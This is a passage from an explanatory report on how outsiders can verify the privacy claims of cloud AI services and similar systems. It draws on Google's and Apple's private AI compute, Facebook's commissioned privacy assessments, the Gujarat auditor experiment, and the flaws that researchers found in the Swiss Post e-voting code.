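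The audit is fairly good evidence about protection against insiders, because Google wants to stop them too and had little reason to mislead a firm it had hired to find weaknesses. A screen share can reveal a careless setting, but it is almost useless against an organisation that intends to deceive, because that organisation controls what appears on the screen. The promise that "not even Google" can access the data therefore goes beyond what the auditor confirmed.

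The relay is an exception because it hides the sender's address from Google as a whole, provided that Cloudflare and Fastly do not help Google identify senders. Anderson and colleagues thought a court order was the most likely reason they would do so. The text of a request may still identify the sender.

### Does Google have to keep this power?

Anderson and colleagues argue that the operator's power is unavoidable. A chip has to work on readable data to run the model, and whoever designs the chip could add a hidden way to copy that data out. Computing on encrypted data would prevent this, but it remains far too slow for large models, even with tools such as Google's HEIR, which converts trained models to work on encrypted inputs. Several independent companies could instead each process a scrambled share of the request, but that is also impractical at this scale. Users must therefore trust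 Google, which makes the TPU.

But the argument only shows that users must trust the maker of the chip, not that Google must be able to change the software in secret, as it could through Borg Prime. Google could misuse Borg Prime just by approving a different program, while hiding a copying circuit in a TPU would require it to design and manufacture altered chips and install them in its data centres.

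That second route would be much harder to hide if the phone checked the attestation itself. The app from sol pbc, which makes a private journal, already does this. According to *confidential processing* (jer and extro, 2026), the app checks signed evidence from AMD's processor and Nvidia's GPU before it sends anything to the machine the company rents in Microsoft's cloud. The approved values are part of the app's open-source release, so the company cannot change them without publishing a new version. This is the company's own description, but other programmers can compare it with the code.

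Google's frontend also runs on AMD hardware, so a phone could check AMD's signature on it in much the same way. The table shows what that check would achieve and what publishing the server programs would add.

| What Google might do | Phone checks attestation against a public log | Google also publishes the server programs |
|---|---|---|
| Have Borg Prime approve a frontend that is not in the log | The phone refuses to connect | No further help needed |
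| Add a frontend to the log that copies user data | The phone accepts it | A researcher could find the copying |
| Change the phone's app so that it skips the check | No protection | No protection, unless researchers also inspect the app |
| Alter the TPU or its built-in software | No protection | No protection |

The last row shows the part of NCC Group's argument that still holds. The keys that sign statements about the TPU machines belong to Titan, Google's own security chip, so a forged statement would still carry a genuine Google signature. If a service uses AMD and Nvidia chips, users don't have to trust the operator alone, because it would need a chip maker's help to forge the evidence.

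Anderson and colleagues also wrote that they knew of no commercially reasonable protection that Google had failed to adopt. That is hard to reconcile with Google's reply in the same report, which lists outside inspection of attestation as a future step and says it would help against "undiscoverable modification of the system". Google also offers its cloud customers software for such checks, which lets a customer's app confirm that an AI server is running an authorised program before sending it a prompt. Google's *Don't Trust, Verify* recommends hardware-signed evidence to developers for the same reason. Apple now runs part of its private AI service on Google's cloud and insists on verification by outside researchers there, according to its *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*.

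Google may have had practical reasons to launch without this. It updates its servers often, and phones would need a current list of approved software after every update. But WhatsApp had already built a system that does this for a very large number of phones.

### Publishing a fingerprint without the program

At launch, Google published fingerprints of the programs on its servers in a public ledger, but not the programs themselves. Nobody can reconstruct a program from its fingerprint, so a researcher without a copy of the program can see from the ledger when Google approved a new program, but not what it does.

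The ledger still lets an auditor, a court or a whistle-blower who later obtains a program check whether Google had listed it, so Google cannot quietly substitute a cleaner version. Researchers could check much more if Google published the program itself. They could take it apart, look for code that stores or sends data, and compare each release with the previous one, though they would still need attestation evidence that a server was running it. Google had not published any source code for the service either, according to the essay *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*.

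Even NCC Group had trouble with the ledger. Google's instructions did not explain how to recognise the correct signing keys, so an auditor who followed them would have accepted entries signed with anyone's key. The checking tool also repeated whatever text it received, which let NCC Group make it display a fake entry as valid. Google says it has since fixed the tool.

They also could not tell whether some programs read security settings from separate files that the ledger does not cover. WhatsApp had a high-severity flaw of that kind. Anderson and colleagues concluded that only Google, and auditors it grants internal access, could verify whether anyone had tampered with the system.

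Pixel owners can see in their phone's network log when a feature has used Private AI Compute. The log records that a request left the phone, but not how the server handled it.

### What Google has done since

In November 2025 Google announced plans for future releases. Experts would be able to inspect the attestation evidence from phones and servers. Outside firms would do more audits, and Google would open more code and programs to inspection. Google would also extend its bug bounty, which pays researchers who report security holes, to Private AI Compute specifically.

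Google has kept its promise of further audits. The related work listed beside Trail of Bits' *Google Longfellow* (2025), a review of a different Google project, includes a September 2026 audit of Private AI Compute's "Secure Server-Side Memory". This new feature, which Google announced that month in Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026), would let the service remember things between requests. Nothing in the audit's title suggests that Trail of Bits also examined Borg Prime or the AMD platform.

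There is less evidence that Google has kept its promise to let outsiders inspect its programs. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* that Google published an updated technical brief and a tamper-proof public record of its server software alongside the audit results. Google already had a public ledger of fingerprints at launch, and Pogorelec does not say whether the new record includes the programs themselves. Google has also invited privacy experts to review the design and the methods for verifying it, but that does not by itself give them the software.

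It is unclear whether researchers can now claim a bounty for flaws in Private AI Compute. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* reports that the company's reward programmes paid out more than $17 million that year, the most ever, but that total covers all of Google's products.

On 9 November 2026 Google announced the TPU 8tx, which it and AMD describe as the first cloud TPU system with hardware-enforced confidential computing. According to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*, an AMD processor checks the identity and security settings of each TPU before giving it access to protected memory. In principle, the evidence about the TPUs could then include another company's signature. But Google still designs the TPU, key security details remain unpublished, and TechRadar describes the 8tx as a product for cloud customers, without mentioning Private AI Compute.

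Attestation is the most important promise because it would reduce users' dependence on Borg Prime. Pogorelec reports that phones and other devices "will be able to" verify the server software before they send personal data. This feature was still planned in September 2026, ten months after the launch.

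## Who pays the auditor: Facebook's privacy assessments and an experiment in Gujarat

Meta and Google each hired the firms that audited their private AI services and limited what those firms could examine. Most audits of private companies work this way. This gives an auditor a reason to please the client, and a reader cannot tell from a single report whether the auditor did so. Such bias shows up only when somebody checks the auditor's work afterwards. That has happened with audits of Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, and of several hundred factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

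### How a company commissions an audit

The company usually asks a few firms for proposals and picks one. Honest firms differ in how strictly they grade, as the two WhatsApp audits did, so a company that wanted a favorable report could get one by choosing a lenient firm that believed every grade it gave.

The contract lists the components the auditors will examine. The company's engineers know the system best, so they have a large say in the list, and they may well offer the parts they have finished and documented. Google left the AMD platform and the phone apps out of NCC Group's review. An auditor can describe every listed component accurately and still miss the worst flaw because it is in a component that isn't listed.

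The fee covers a fixed number of days. If one firm proposes 60 days and another 30, the shorter review costs less, but its consultants mostly catch the flaws that are easy to find. Their report lists fewer problems, which can make the software look better than it is.

The firm then sends the client a draft, which lets the client correct factual errors and fix security holes before attackers can read about them. The client's engineers can also argue that a problem rated "high" severity should be rated "medium", with no users present to object.

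Finally, the company normally decides whether anyone else sees the report. Suppose it commissions reviews from four firms over two years, two go badly, and it publishes only the other two. Outsiders would think the system had passed every review, even though all four firms did honest work.

### What PwC certified at Facebook

In 2011 Facebook agreed to settle a complaint by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The FTC alleged, among other things, that users who restricted their information to "Friends Only" were still sharing it with any app their friends used. The final order (FTC, 2012) required Facebook to run a privacy programme and to obtain an outside assessment of it every two years for 20 years. In a statement published with the order, the commissioners called these assessments "privacy audits".

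Facebook selected the assessor, and an FTC official had to approve the choice. Only the first report went to the FTC automatically. Facebook kept the later ones and had to hand them over within ten days if the agency asked. Each report had to "certify" that the privacy controls were working effectively, so an assessor who concluded otherwise would have left Facebook without the required certification.

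The Daily Herald reported that Facebook chose the accounting firm PwC to do its privacy assessments. In its report for 12 February 2015 to 11 February 2017, PwC concluded that Facebook's controls "were operating with sufficient effectiveness" to protect users' privacy.

During that period, Facebook knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had improperly obtained data on millions of its users, a number later estimated at 87 million. *FOIA Cases*, a page by the campaign group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), dates the collection to 2014 to 2016. Much of the data came from people who had never used the app that collected it but had a friend who did. In 2014 Facebook had announced that it would stop giving developers data about users' friends. According to Chopra (2019), an FTC commissioner at the time, it then let existing developers, including the one who supplied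 Cambridge Analytica, keep getting this data for at least another year. The same kind of sharing had led to the original complaint.

The public learned of PwC's conclusion only after the scandal broke. EPIC (2018) requested the assessments under the Freedom of Information Act in March 2018 and received a redacted copy of the latest one. More than half of its 54 pages were completely blacked out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Audit of Facebook’s privacy practices found no problems* (2018). The newspaper could not tell from the rest whether Facebook had told PwC about Cambridge Analytica. The order's section on assessments did not explicitly require Facebook to do so.

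### A bar of the company's own design

PwC's conclusion may have been correct by the criteria it applied, but Facebook's management had developed those criteria. *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders* (Gray, 2018) examined the redacted reports on Facebook and on Google, which was under a similar order and had also hired PwC. Megan Gray, a lawyer who had previously worked at the FTC, found that both reports started from "management assertions", the accountants' term for the company's own description of its controls. PwC then looked for evidence that the description was true.

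Gray thought both were probably SOC 2 assurance reports. She quoted a security specialist who compared the process to a high jump in which the company designs its own bar, decides how to jump over it, and jumps, and the certifier confirms that the jump took place.

Gray considered the seven points in the Google report so vague or repetitive that they meant little. They included having a written privacy programme, having staff who work on it, and adjusting it when the business changes. PwC confirmed, for instance, that Google had a public privacy policy and trained some of its employees. Gray used another specialist's example to show what was missing. An assessor checks that the company has a rule against weak passwords, while a stricter auditor tries to set a weak password and sees whether the system accepts it.

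She also found no sign that either company had mapped where its users' data went, which is usually the central step in a privacy audit. A map of Facebook's data would have had to include the flow from users' friends to outside developers. But Gray could read only the redacted versions, so some of what she didn't find may have been redacted.

These weaknesses were known before the scandal. Chris Hoofnagle, a privacy scholar at Berkeley, had studied the reports on Google and TRENDnet, which makes home security cameras. Hoofnagle (2016) pointed out that in accounting an "assessment" is less intense than an audit. According to the abstract in Public Citizen's *Hoofnagle on the FTC’s Privacy Assessments*, he argued that many policymakers mistook these reports for rigorous audits, and that the confusion let both the FTC and the companies present them as effective oversight. He also wondered how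 the 22-page public version of Google's first assessment could cover every Google product. PwC later appeared to concede to the *New York Times* that the assessed company sets the standard, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

Chopra put more weight on who paid PwC. In his dissent from the 2019 settlement, he noted that Facebook's violations happened while PwC was assessing the company, and argued that paid monitors often lack independence from the firms that pay them. The public evidence supports Gray's explanation better, because her account of the method comes from the assessment reports, while no published document shows PwC softening a finding to keep a client. Still, Facebook could choose such undemanding criteria only because it commissioned the work.

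### PwC's next report

PwC's next report, for February 2017 to February 2019, was very different. The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy* describes a copy the newspaper obtained. PwC said it could not complete the assessment, but would have found the controls "not operating with sufficient effectiveness" if it had. Facebook had no adequate procedure for handling misuse of data by outsiders. It had also failed to properly authorise developers, manage privacy training and vet new products.

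PwC gave this report to Facebook on 6 June 2019. By then the FTC had been investigating for more than a year and Congress had questioned Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive. A commissioned auditor can evidently give its client a damning report, but the FTC learned little from this one that it was not already finding out itself. The controls may have got worse since 2017, but it seems likelier that PwC examined them more closely once a lenient report could damage its reputation.

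### What the 2019 order changed

In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a stricter order. The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* records that the agency had accused Facebook of misleading users about their control over their data and about what outsiders could see, and of failing to maintain a reasonable privacy programme. The new terms, including rules on assessments that also apply to WhatsApp, are in the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019).

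| | 2012 order | 2019 order |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the assessor | Facebook, with an FTC official's approval | Facebook, with approval from the FTC and a committee of independent directors |
| Who can dismiss the assessor | No rule | Facebook, if a majority of that committee agrees |
| What the assessor must deliver | A certificate that the controls work | A list of any gaps or weaknesses |
| Evidence | Whatever the profession generally accepts | Specific evidence, with an explanation of why it is enough; no finding may rest mainly on management's word |
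| What Facebook must tell the assessor | No explicit rule | All material facts |
| Who receives the report | The FTC gets the first one, and later ones on request | The FTC gets every one within ten days of completion |

The assessor also meets the directors' committee every quarter, partly without managers present. Facebook must tell the assessor and the FTC within 30 days if it confirms that an outside developer has misused the data of 500 or more users. This rule would have required Facebook to tell PwC about Cambridge Analytica.

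Facebook still chooses the assessor, and it hired the consulting firm Protiviti. In *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment*, Protti (2021), Facebook's chief privacy officer for products, wrote that the new oversight had already improved almost every aspect of the company's approach to privacy. But Protiviti's July 2021 report had found "gaps and weaknesses", according to Insurance Journal (2023). In 2023 the FTC relied on those findings when it proposed further restrictions, including a ban on making money from children's data. The FTC alleged that the deficiencies posed substantial risks to the public (*Frequently Asked Questions about the Proposed Changes to the 2020 Privacy Order*). Meta called the case baseless and said it had spent vast resources on its privacy programme.

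Protiviti also praised Facebook, saying the company had in effect created a new privacy programme, according to MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance*. Most of the rest of the assessment was blacked out. The FTC decided what to redact after hearing from Meta and Protiviti.

Facebook was still the client, but the report was critical enough for the regulator to base a case on it. It probably helped that the order required the assessor to identify weaknesses rather than issue a certificate, and that the regulator would read the report. The change of firm may also have mattered, but we can't separate its effect from that of the order using one company's history.

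### The trial in Gujarat

Economists have tested the effect of auditors' incentives directly. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat. The state already required such plants to have a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who measured its air and water pollution and reported the readings to the state regulator.

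The researchers randomly picked 233 plants for a new system and left the other 240 as they were. Under the new system:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, set high enough to cover proper measurements.
- Independent technical staff returned to a random sample of the plants and repeated the readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings proved accurate.

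Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of the ordinary plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke. Repeat measurements found that 59% did, so at least 52 of every 100 plants were over the limit but had been reported as compliant. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit.

Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Some of them worked for both groups of plants in the same year and were more truthful under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Plants in the new system also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the normal variation between plants. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

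The researchers introduced the changes together, so the trial cannot show how much each one contributed. A firm that audits a cloud service could copy some of them much more easily than others.

### From smokestacks to source code

Dishonest auditors in Gujarat wrote down false numbers. Nobody has shown that PwC or the firms that reviewed WhatsApp and Google did anything like that, and the concern about their reviews is scope and criteria. Assigning auditors at random would not have helped much at Facebook, because any accounting firm given the job would have received the same management assertions and could have certified them just as honestly.

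Repeat checks should carry over better, but software has no equivalent of a dust reading. If a second technician measures 300 where the auditor wrote 140, the discrepancy needs an explanation, whereas two security firms may grade the same flaw differently in good faith. A repeat check would work best on plain facts, such as whether a server writes a crash file. Someone could also plant a few known flaws in a test copy of the code and count how many the auditors find. That would measure their diligence without relying on anyone's grades.

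Assigning auditors at random would be hard too. Gujarat had many auditors who could do much the same job, while few firms know how to attack a trusted execution environment. Someone would also need the authority to assign them. A central fund is easier to imagine, since several AI companies could pay into it and let an outside board choose the auditors and the scope of the audits.

The plants in Gujarat had a reason to cut pollution because the regulator could punish them for polluting. When a company volunteers for an audit of its AI service, no regulator is waiting for the result, so publishing the result has to give the company a reason to fix what the audit finds.

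### What else disciplines an auditor

Defenders of paid auditors usually argue that a report is worth buying only if people believe it. A security firm that missed an obvious hole in WhatsApp would find it harder to sell its next review. The prospect of repeat business tempts auditors to be lenient, but they do not always give in. NCC Group reviewed two Google products in 2025 and was still blunt about Google's power over user data, and Meta let Trail of Bits publish its high-severity findings.

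Accountants also have professional duties. EY (2022), which took over Google's privacy assessment for 2016 to 2018, stated that it must follow the technical and ethical standards of the American accounting profession. Such duties help most if somebody enforces them. Gray notes that in 2011 the US regulator of company auditors published serious criticisms of more than a third of the PwC financial audits it inspected, including that auditors relied too much on what managers said. She could find no comparable oversight of the standards that governed the privacy reports, and security consultants have no equivalent regulator.

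When an auditor publishes its methods, outsiders can partly judge the audit for themselves. NCC Group listed the days it spent on each part of Google's system and named the parts it left out, so readers can see what its conclusions cover. An ordinary SOC 2 report is confidential, which means far fewer people can challenge it.

In March 2026, TechCrunch reported that an anonymous writer had accused Delve, a start-up whose software helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports, of generating auditors' conclusions before any auditor had reviewed the evidence. Delve denied the accusations and said that independent auditors issue the final reports. A customer who holds one of those reports is unlikely to be able to tell whether the accusation is true, because the evidence behind the report stays with the company and the auditor.

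### Proposals for separating the auditor from the client

Gray's main proposal was for the FTC to hire and direct the assessors while the company pays. She found a partial precedent in the FTC's settlement with Herbalife, a seller of diet products, which requires the compliance auditor to get the agency's advance approval for its work plan and budget. She also wanted the FTC to publish more of each report and have assessors investigate credible complaints from the public. Investigating a privacy group's complaint about friends' data could then have become part of PwC's job.

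All this oversight takes public money and staff time. William Kovacic, a former FTC commissioner, told the Daily Herald that the country had been trying to do it "on the cheap".

Miles Brundage, formerly a policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the nonprofit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to promote independent audits of the leading AI developers. Its paper *Frontier AI Auditing* sets out four levels of assurance. The lowest resembles the limited-access outside testing that companies already buy, and the highest would be strong enough to verify a treaty between rival states. Brundage has suggested that insurers, investors and large customers could insist on audits even if no law requires them. The paper is mostly about safety and security, but the levels would be useful for privacy claims too, because they would show readers how much access the auditors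 had.

Without waiting for any of this, a company could publish the audit's scope before the work starts and promise to release the report whatever the result. It then couldn't quietly narrow the scope halfway through or, if it kept its promise, bury a bad review.

### Who pays people to read public code

Public source code avoids the problem of a company choosing its own auditor. Anyone can read the code, choose which part to attack and publish the result without showing the company a draft, but usually nobody pays for this work.

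The best-known example of a serious flaw going unnoticed in public code is Heartbleed, in OpenSSL, an open-source library that encrypts a large share of web traffic. Heartbleed let attackers read passwords and keys from a server's memory. Two teams independently disclosed it in April 2014, after the faulty code had been public for about two years. The OpenSSL project had been receiving around $2,000 a year in donations. The people who found the flaw worked for Google and Codenomicon, a Finnish security company, which paid them to do that kind of work.

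Bounties are the most direct way to pay independent readers, but they have their own biases. The operator usually writes the rules, so it can exclude a component from a bounty, as it can from an audit. A bounty also pays only for flaws, so a researcher who searches carefully for a week and finds none earns nothing. Researchers therefore look where flaws are likely and have a reason to exaggerate what they find. Some submit reports without checking them. The open-source project curl, whose data-transfer software is widely used in other programs, ended its bounty in January 2026 after a flood of worthless reports, many of them written by AI.

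Customers can also pay for an audit. Before signing a contract for an AI service with public source code, a hospital or bank can hire a firm to read the code, and it has every reason to want to know about problems. But if it keeps the results private, the next customer has to pay for the same work again. Competitors can read the code for free and will readily publish any flaws they find, but they have little incentive to report that a rival's service is sound.

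## Swiss Post's e-voting system: flaws found after the code was published

The WhatsApp and Google audits cannot show what public code would have added, because neither company has published the full source code of its servers. Swiss Post, the state-owned postal company, hired experts to review its online voting system in private, then released the source code in February 2019, as the law required. Within five weeks, outside researchers showed how a dishonest server could change votes and still pass the check designed to detect such changes.

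That check, much like attestation in a private AI service, was supposed to let people trust the result without trusting whoever ran the servers.

### Who had checked the system

The Spanish company Scytl wrote the software. From 2016, four Swiss cantons (the country's states) adopted a version with "individual verifiability", which lets each voter check that the system has recorded their vote correctly. This version was certified for use by up to 50% of voters, as Haines, Lewis and colleagues explain in *How not to prove your election outcome*. A newer version, meant for all voters, added "universal verifiability", a mathematical check that nobody has altered votes before the count.

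The cantons had to make sure that an independent body examined the system. The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Trust in E-Voting* (2018), a set of slides from the government office that authorises e-voting, lists what the rules required:

- a proof that the cryptographic protocol met the legal requirements, and an audit of that proof
- certification of the software at level EAL2 or EAL4 of an international standard (at EAL4, the examiner reads at least part of the source code)
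- certification under ISO 27001, a standard for how an organisation manages information security
- publication of the source code

In one closed review, from January to May 2017, reviewers studied the protocol's models and proofs and concluded that the proofs met the Chancellery's requirements (*Summary of the Review of Electronic Voting Protocols, Models and Proofs*, 2017). The accounting firm KPMG also issued certificates that year for the system's infrastructure, operation and functions.

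It is less clear how far the newer version had progressed toward certification. In a March 2019 press release, *Error in the source code discovered and rectified*, Swiss Post calls the published code "certified", while Haines and colleagues write that an application was still under way for the certificate that would open the system to all voters.

### Public code with a confidentiality agreement

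Swiss Post released the code on 7 February 2019, but only to people who accepted a confidentiality agreement. The agreement required them to wait 45 days after their last exchange with the code's owners about a flaw before publishing it.

Copies soon circulated online. Sarah Jamie Lewis of the Open Privacy Research Society, Olivier Pereira of the Belgian university UCLouvain and Vanessa Teague of the University of Melbourne downloaded one without registering. Researchers with official access confirmed that it was genuine. Lewis, Pereira and Teague published their first finding on 12 March.

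### How a server could swap votes and pass the check

An online voting system has to separate votes from voters before anyone decrypts the votes. Swiss Post's system passed the encrypted votes through several servers in turn. Each server shuffled and re-encrypted them so that nobody could match the votes going in with the votes coming out. A dishonest server could replace some votes during this step, so each server had to supply a mathematical proof that it had passed on the same votes.

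*Ceci n'est pas une preuve* (Lewis, Pereira and Teague, 2019) gives an example with four votes, adapted here with names and small numbers to make it easier to follow. Two votes are for Anna, one for Ben and one for Clara. The server replaces the second vote for Anna with a copy of the vote for Ben, so Ben wins.

The proof assigns each vote a weight derived from a number the server cannot predict. Here the weights are 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. The first check confirms that the server used exactly these weights, in some order. The second check compares each candidate's total weight before and after the shuffle. Both checks work on encrypted values, so they don't reveal anyone's vote.

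| Vote received | Vote passed on | Weight in the first check | Weight in the second check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Anna | 10 | 110 |
| Anna | Ben | 100 | 0 |
| Ben | Ben | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Clara | Clara | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Before the shuffle, Anna's total is 110 and Ben's is 1,000. With the proper weights, the altered votes would give Anna 10 and Ben 1,100, and the second check would fail. With the weights in the last column, the totals are again 110 and 1,000, so the check succeeds. To cheat, the server has to use one set of weights in the first check and a different set in the second.

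A commitment is supposed to prevent this. It works like a sealed envelope. The server publishes a number calculated from its weights and should then be unable to change them. The calculation uses public base numbers, such as 2 and 8. To commit to the value 4, the server picks a random number, say 5, and publishes 2⁵ × 8⁴, which is 131,072. But 8 is 2³, and a server that knows this can work out that 2¹⁴ × 8¹ is also 131,072. It can then claim that it committed to 1 all along.

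It is easy to see that 8 is 2 to the power of 3, but the real system keeps only the remainder after division by a prime number more than 600 digits long, and nobody knows a practical way to find the exponent that links two properly chosen bases. Cryptographers call that exponent a trapdoor, and the commitment is binding only if the server doesn't know it.

In Scytl's code, each server picked secret exponents and calculated its own bases from them. The server therefore had the trapdoor in its memory, and the check was reliable only if the server deleted it. An auditor could not tell from the finished proof whether it had. Lewis and colleagues published forged proofs that passed the check, so that anyone could try them.

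Their first attack worked only if the server had the random values used to encrypt the votes it changed, which it could get by infecting voters' computers. A second attack did not need those values but worked only with certain ways of encoding the candidates. The fix was to generate the bases with a public procedure that anyone can repeat.

Swiss Post correctly pointed out that an attacker would have needed control of its secured servers and help from several insiders, but the check was meant to catch such people. The law required it to work even if only one server-side component was trustworthy.

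### Flaws that 3,000 hackers did not find

Swiss Post also invited hackers to attack a test version of the system between 25 February and 24 March. More than 3,000 took part, and none broke into the servers, changed a vote or learned how anyone had voted. Outside attacks were very unlikely to reveal the shuffle flaw, because an honest server with the flaw behaves normally, so the researchers had to read the code to find it.

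Lewis, Pereira and Teague soon found more flaws. One affected individual verifiability, and therefore also the version that four cantons already used. Voters received a paper sheet by post with a secret code for each possible answer. After they voted, their screen was supposed to display the code for their choice. But a mistake in the cryptography let malicious software on a voter's computer send a nonsense vote and still obtain the correct code, so the voter would have seen nothing wrong.

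Swiss Post (2019) ruled out any manipulation of past votes, because manipulation would have produced nonsense votes that officials would have seen when they decrypted the ballot box. Even so, the cantons had held real votes on a system that lacked a protection the law required.

Swiss Post withdrew the system from the national vote of 19 May 2019. The Swiss Federal Chancellery hired Pereira and Teague, along with the security firm Oneconsult and a team from the Bern University of Applied Sciences, to review the version that the cantons had been using, according to its *Review Swiss Post system with individual verifiability 2019*. The reviewers approved of Swiss Post's operating procedures but found further flaws in the system. In July Swiss Post announced that it was giving up that version.

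### Why the earlier checks missed the flaws

Scytl had written a formal proof that the newer version was secure, but the proof assumed that the shuffle check worked and did not cover how the servers chose their bases. Lewis and colleagues saw no reason to think the proof itself contained an error. An expert could therefore confirm every step of the proof and still miss the flaw, which was in the code.

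Swiss Post said the flaw had been known since 2017 and that Scytl had not fully corrected it. Scytl (2019) called this a misinterpretation. If Swiss Post was right, somebody found the flaw before the code was published, but nobody made sure it was fully fixed. Readers of the WhatsApp audits similarly cannot confirm most of Meta's fixes for themselves.

The Swiss Federal Chancellery's official review, *Redesign and relaunch of trials* (2020), concluded that the existing control and certification processes "were not effective enough". The outside experts it consulted thought certification mattered less than having knowledgeable people examine the system. They wanted cryptographers to check the source code as well as the protocol, with no gaps in scope. This suggests that the earlier checks missed the shuffle flaw because they examined the mathematics and the code separately.

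The experts also advised having the federal government or an independent committee commission the examinations, so that the operator could not choose its own examiners. They opposed confidentiality agreements for the source code and recommended a permanent bounty that would also pay for finding errors in code and documents. Most favoured publishing the examiners' reports, though some worried that poor reports would damage public trust.

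### Public code, hired experts and a bounty

The system that returned to use in 2023 gets all three kinds of scrutiny. From early 2021, Swiss Post published its code and documents in stages on GitLab, a platform for sharing code. In July 2021, the Chancellery hired several expert groups to examine the cryptography, software, infrastructure and operations, according to Swiss Post's *Independent audit*.

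The hired experts reached different conclusions. Basin (2021), in *Review of Symbolic Proofs for Swiss Post's Voting System*, found the models of the protocol well made and confirmed the proofs with a checking program. Other reviewers in that round reported significant gaps in the specification and proofs, and kept finding problems they had overlooked. Both findings can be true because a symbolic model simplifies the protocol and treats the underlying cryptography as perfect.

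Later reviews reported less serious problems. The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Examination of the Swiss Internet voting system*, from June 2025, reported no major finding and one minor one, a missing document. *Review of the Symbolic Models V1.4 of the Swiss Post Voting System* (Radomirović, Boureanu and Schneider, December 2025) examined changes to the symbolic models. Its scope excluded the cryptographic proofs, so the Chancellery has to rely on other reviewers to find flaws like the one in the shuffle.

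The law also requires repeated public intrusion tests of the system. In 2024 participants reported four possible flaws, and Swiss Post confirmed one, according to its *Final report on the e-voting public intrusion test* (2024). The 2025 test produced one confirmed report, which did not affect security and earned its finder 500 francs.

Testers found more flaws in the 2026 test, held from 6 to 24 July. Netzwoche's *Ethische Hacker finden 6 Bugs im E-Voting-System der Post* (2026) reports that Swiss Post confirmed six of 85 reports and paid 38,000 francs. Swiss Post rated one flaw as high-severity, one as medium and four as low. The high-severity flaw could have disrupted the voting server but could not have changed any votes.

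The increase doesn't show that the software got worse, because testing also increased. People connected from 5,479 internet addresses, about twice as many as the year before, and Swiss Post offered an extra €3,000 for each of the first three confirmed flaws. It also ran a limited programme with relaxed defences in the test environment, according to Swiss IT Magazine's *Post startet neue Runde für Intrusion Tests am E-Voting-System*.

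In September the Swiss government gave the canton of Neuchâtel a two-year licence to use the system, and the canton planned to start with the November 2026 vote (ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral donne son feu vert aux essais de vote électronique* (2026)).

### How much credit publication deserves

A company that commissions a closed audit has to guess which skills the auditors will need, but if it publishes its code, people with unusual skills can come forward. Few people would have known to look for a trapdoor in a shuffle proof, yet Thomas Haines in Norway and Rolf Haenni in Bern each found the flaw independently of Lewis, Pereira and Teague. This suggests that it was not very hard for the right specialists to spot. Cloud AI services could benefit in the same way because they also use specialised cryptography, such as the blind signatures in Google's system.

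A closed audit by those same specialists might well have found the flaw too. Haenni, Pereira and Teague all later found problems in Swiss Post's system as hired reviewers. The outsiders also saw only the flaws that earlier reviewers had left behind, so it would be unfair to conclude from the order of events that outsiders are better than auditors. Because the code was public, Swiss Post didn't need to know in advance whom to ask.

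In Australia, New South Wales kept the code of its online voting system secret in 2015. In *The New South Wales iVote System*, Halderman and Teague (2015) still found serious flaws, but only once the election was under way. The Australian Capital Territory published the code of its voting machines in March 2024, seven months before an election. By September, Culnane, Conway and colleagues (2024) had shown in *Security analysis of the Australian Capital Territory's eVACS 2020/2024* how to recover the order in which people voted, which could reveal individual votes. They added that nobody could verify that the machines ran the published code.

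These cases support the argument for publishing code, but they also show how small the pool of reviewers is. Teague worked on all three, and Andrew Conway, who helped Lewis and colleagues with the Swiss code, also worked on the Capital Territory case. Specialists in voting security have strong reasons to examine a national voting system, and Swiss law expressly allowed them to study the code and publish their findings. A little-known AI company that publishes its server code may not attract comparable reviewers.

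## Apple's Private Cloud Compute: published binaries and partial source code

Apple voluntarily opened its cloud AI service, Private Cloud Compute, to outside inspection, whereas Swiss law required Swiss Post to publish its source code. Apple did this mainly by publishing binaries. It introduced the service in 2024 to handle requests that are too demanding for iPhones, iPads and Macs to process on their own.

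Outsiders published two sets of flaws in 2026. Researchers in Potsdam and Darmstadt reverse-engineered the software on the user's device and tested the live service with altered data. Drinor Selmanaj, founder of the security company Sentry, found a mistake in the program that sets up the servers.

### Five requirements

Apple designed the service around five requirements:

- Stateless computation. A server uses a request only to answer it and keeps nothing from it afterwards, not even in a log.
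- Enforceable guarantees. Technical limits protect the data, so privacy does not depend on staff following rules or on outside equipment such as load balancers.
- No privileged runtime access. Engineers have no special way into a running server, even during an outage.
- Non-targetability. An attacker cannot go after one user's data without attacking the whole system, which somebody would probably notice.
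- Verifiable transparency. Researchers can check the other guarantees and confirm that the live servers run the software they inspected.

Apple met these requirements partly by leaving out common server features. The servers use Apple's own chips and a cut-down operating system derived from iOS and macOS, with no remote shell and no general-purpose logging. Only log entries of types Apple has approved in advance can leave a server. The disk gets a new random encryption key at every restart, so data that programs wrote earlier becomes unreadable.

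Apple uses an outside relay and blind-signed tokens, as Google does, to make it hard to target particular users. The load balancer therefore doesn't know who is asking when it offers the phone a small group of servers, and the phone encrypts its request for only that group. If Apple had 1,000 servers and each phone encrypted its request for ten of them, a hacked server could decrypt about 1% of all requests, and the attacker could not choose whose.

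### How a phone turns away an unlisted server

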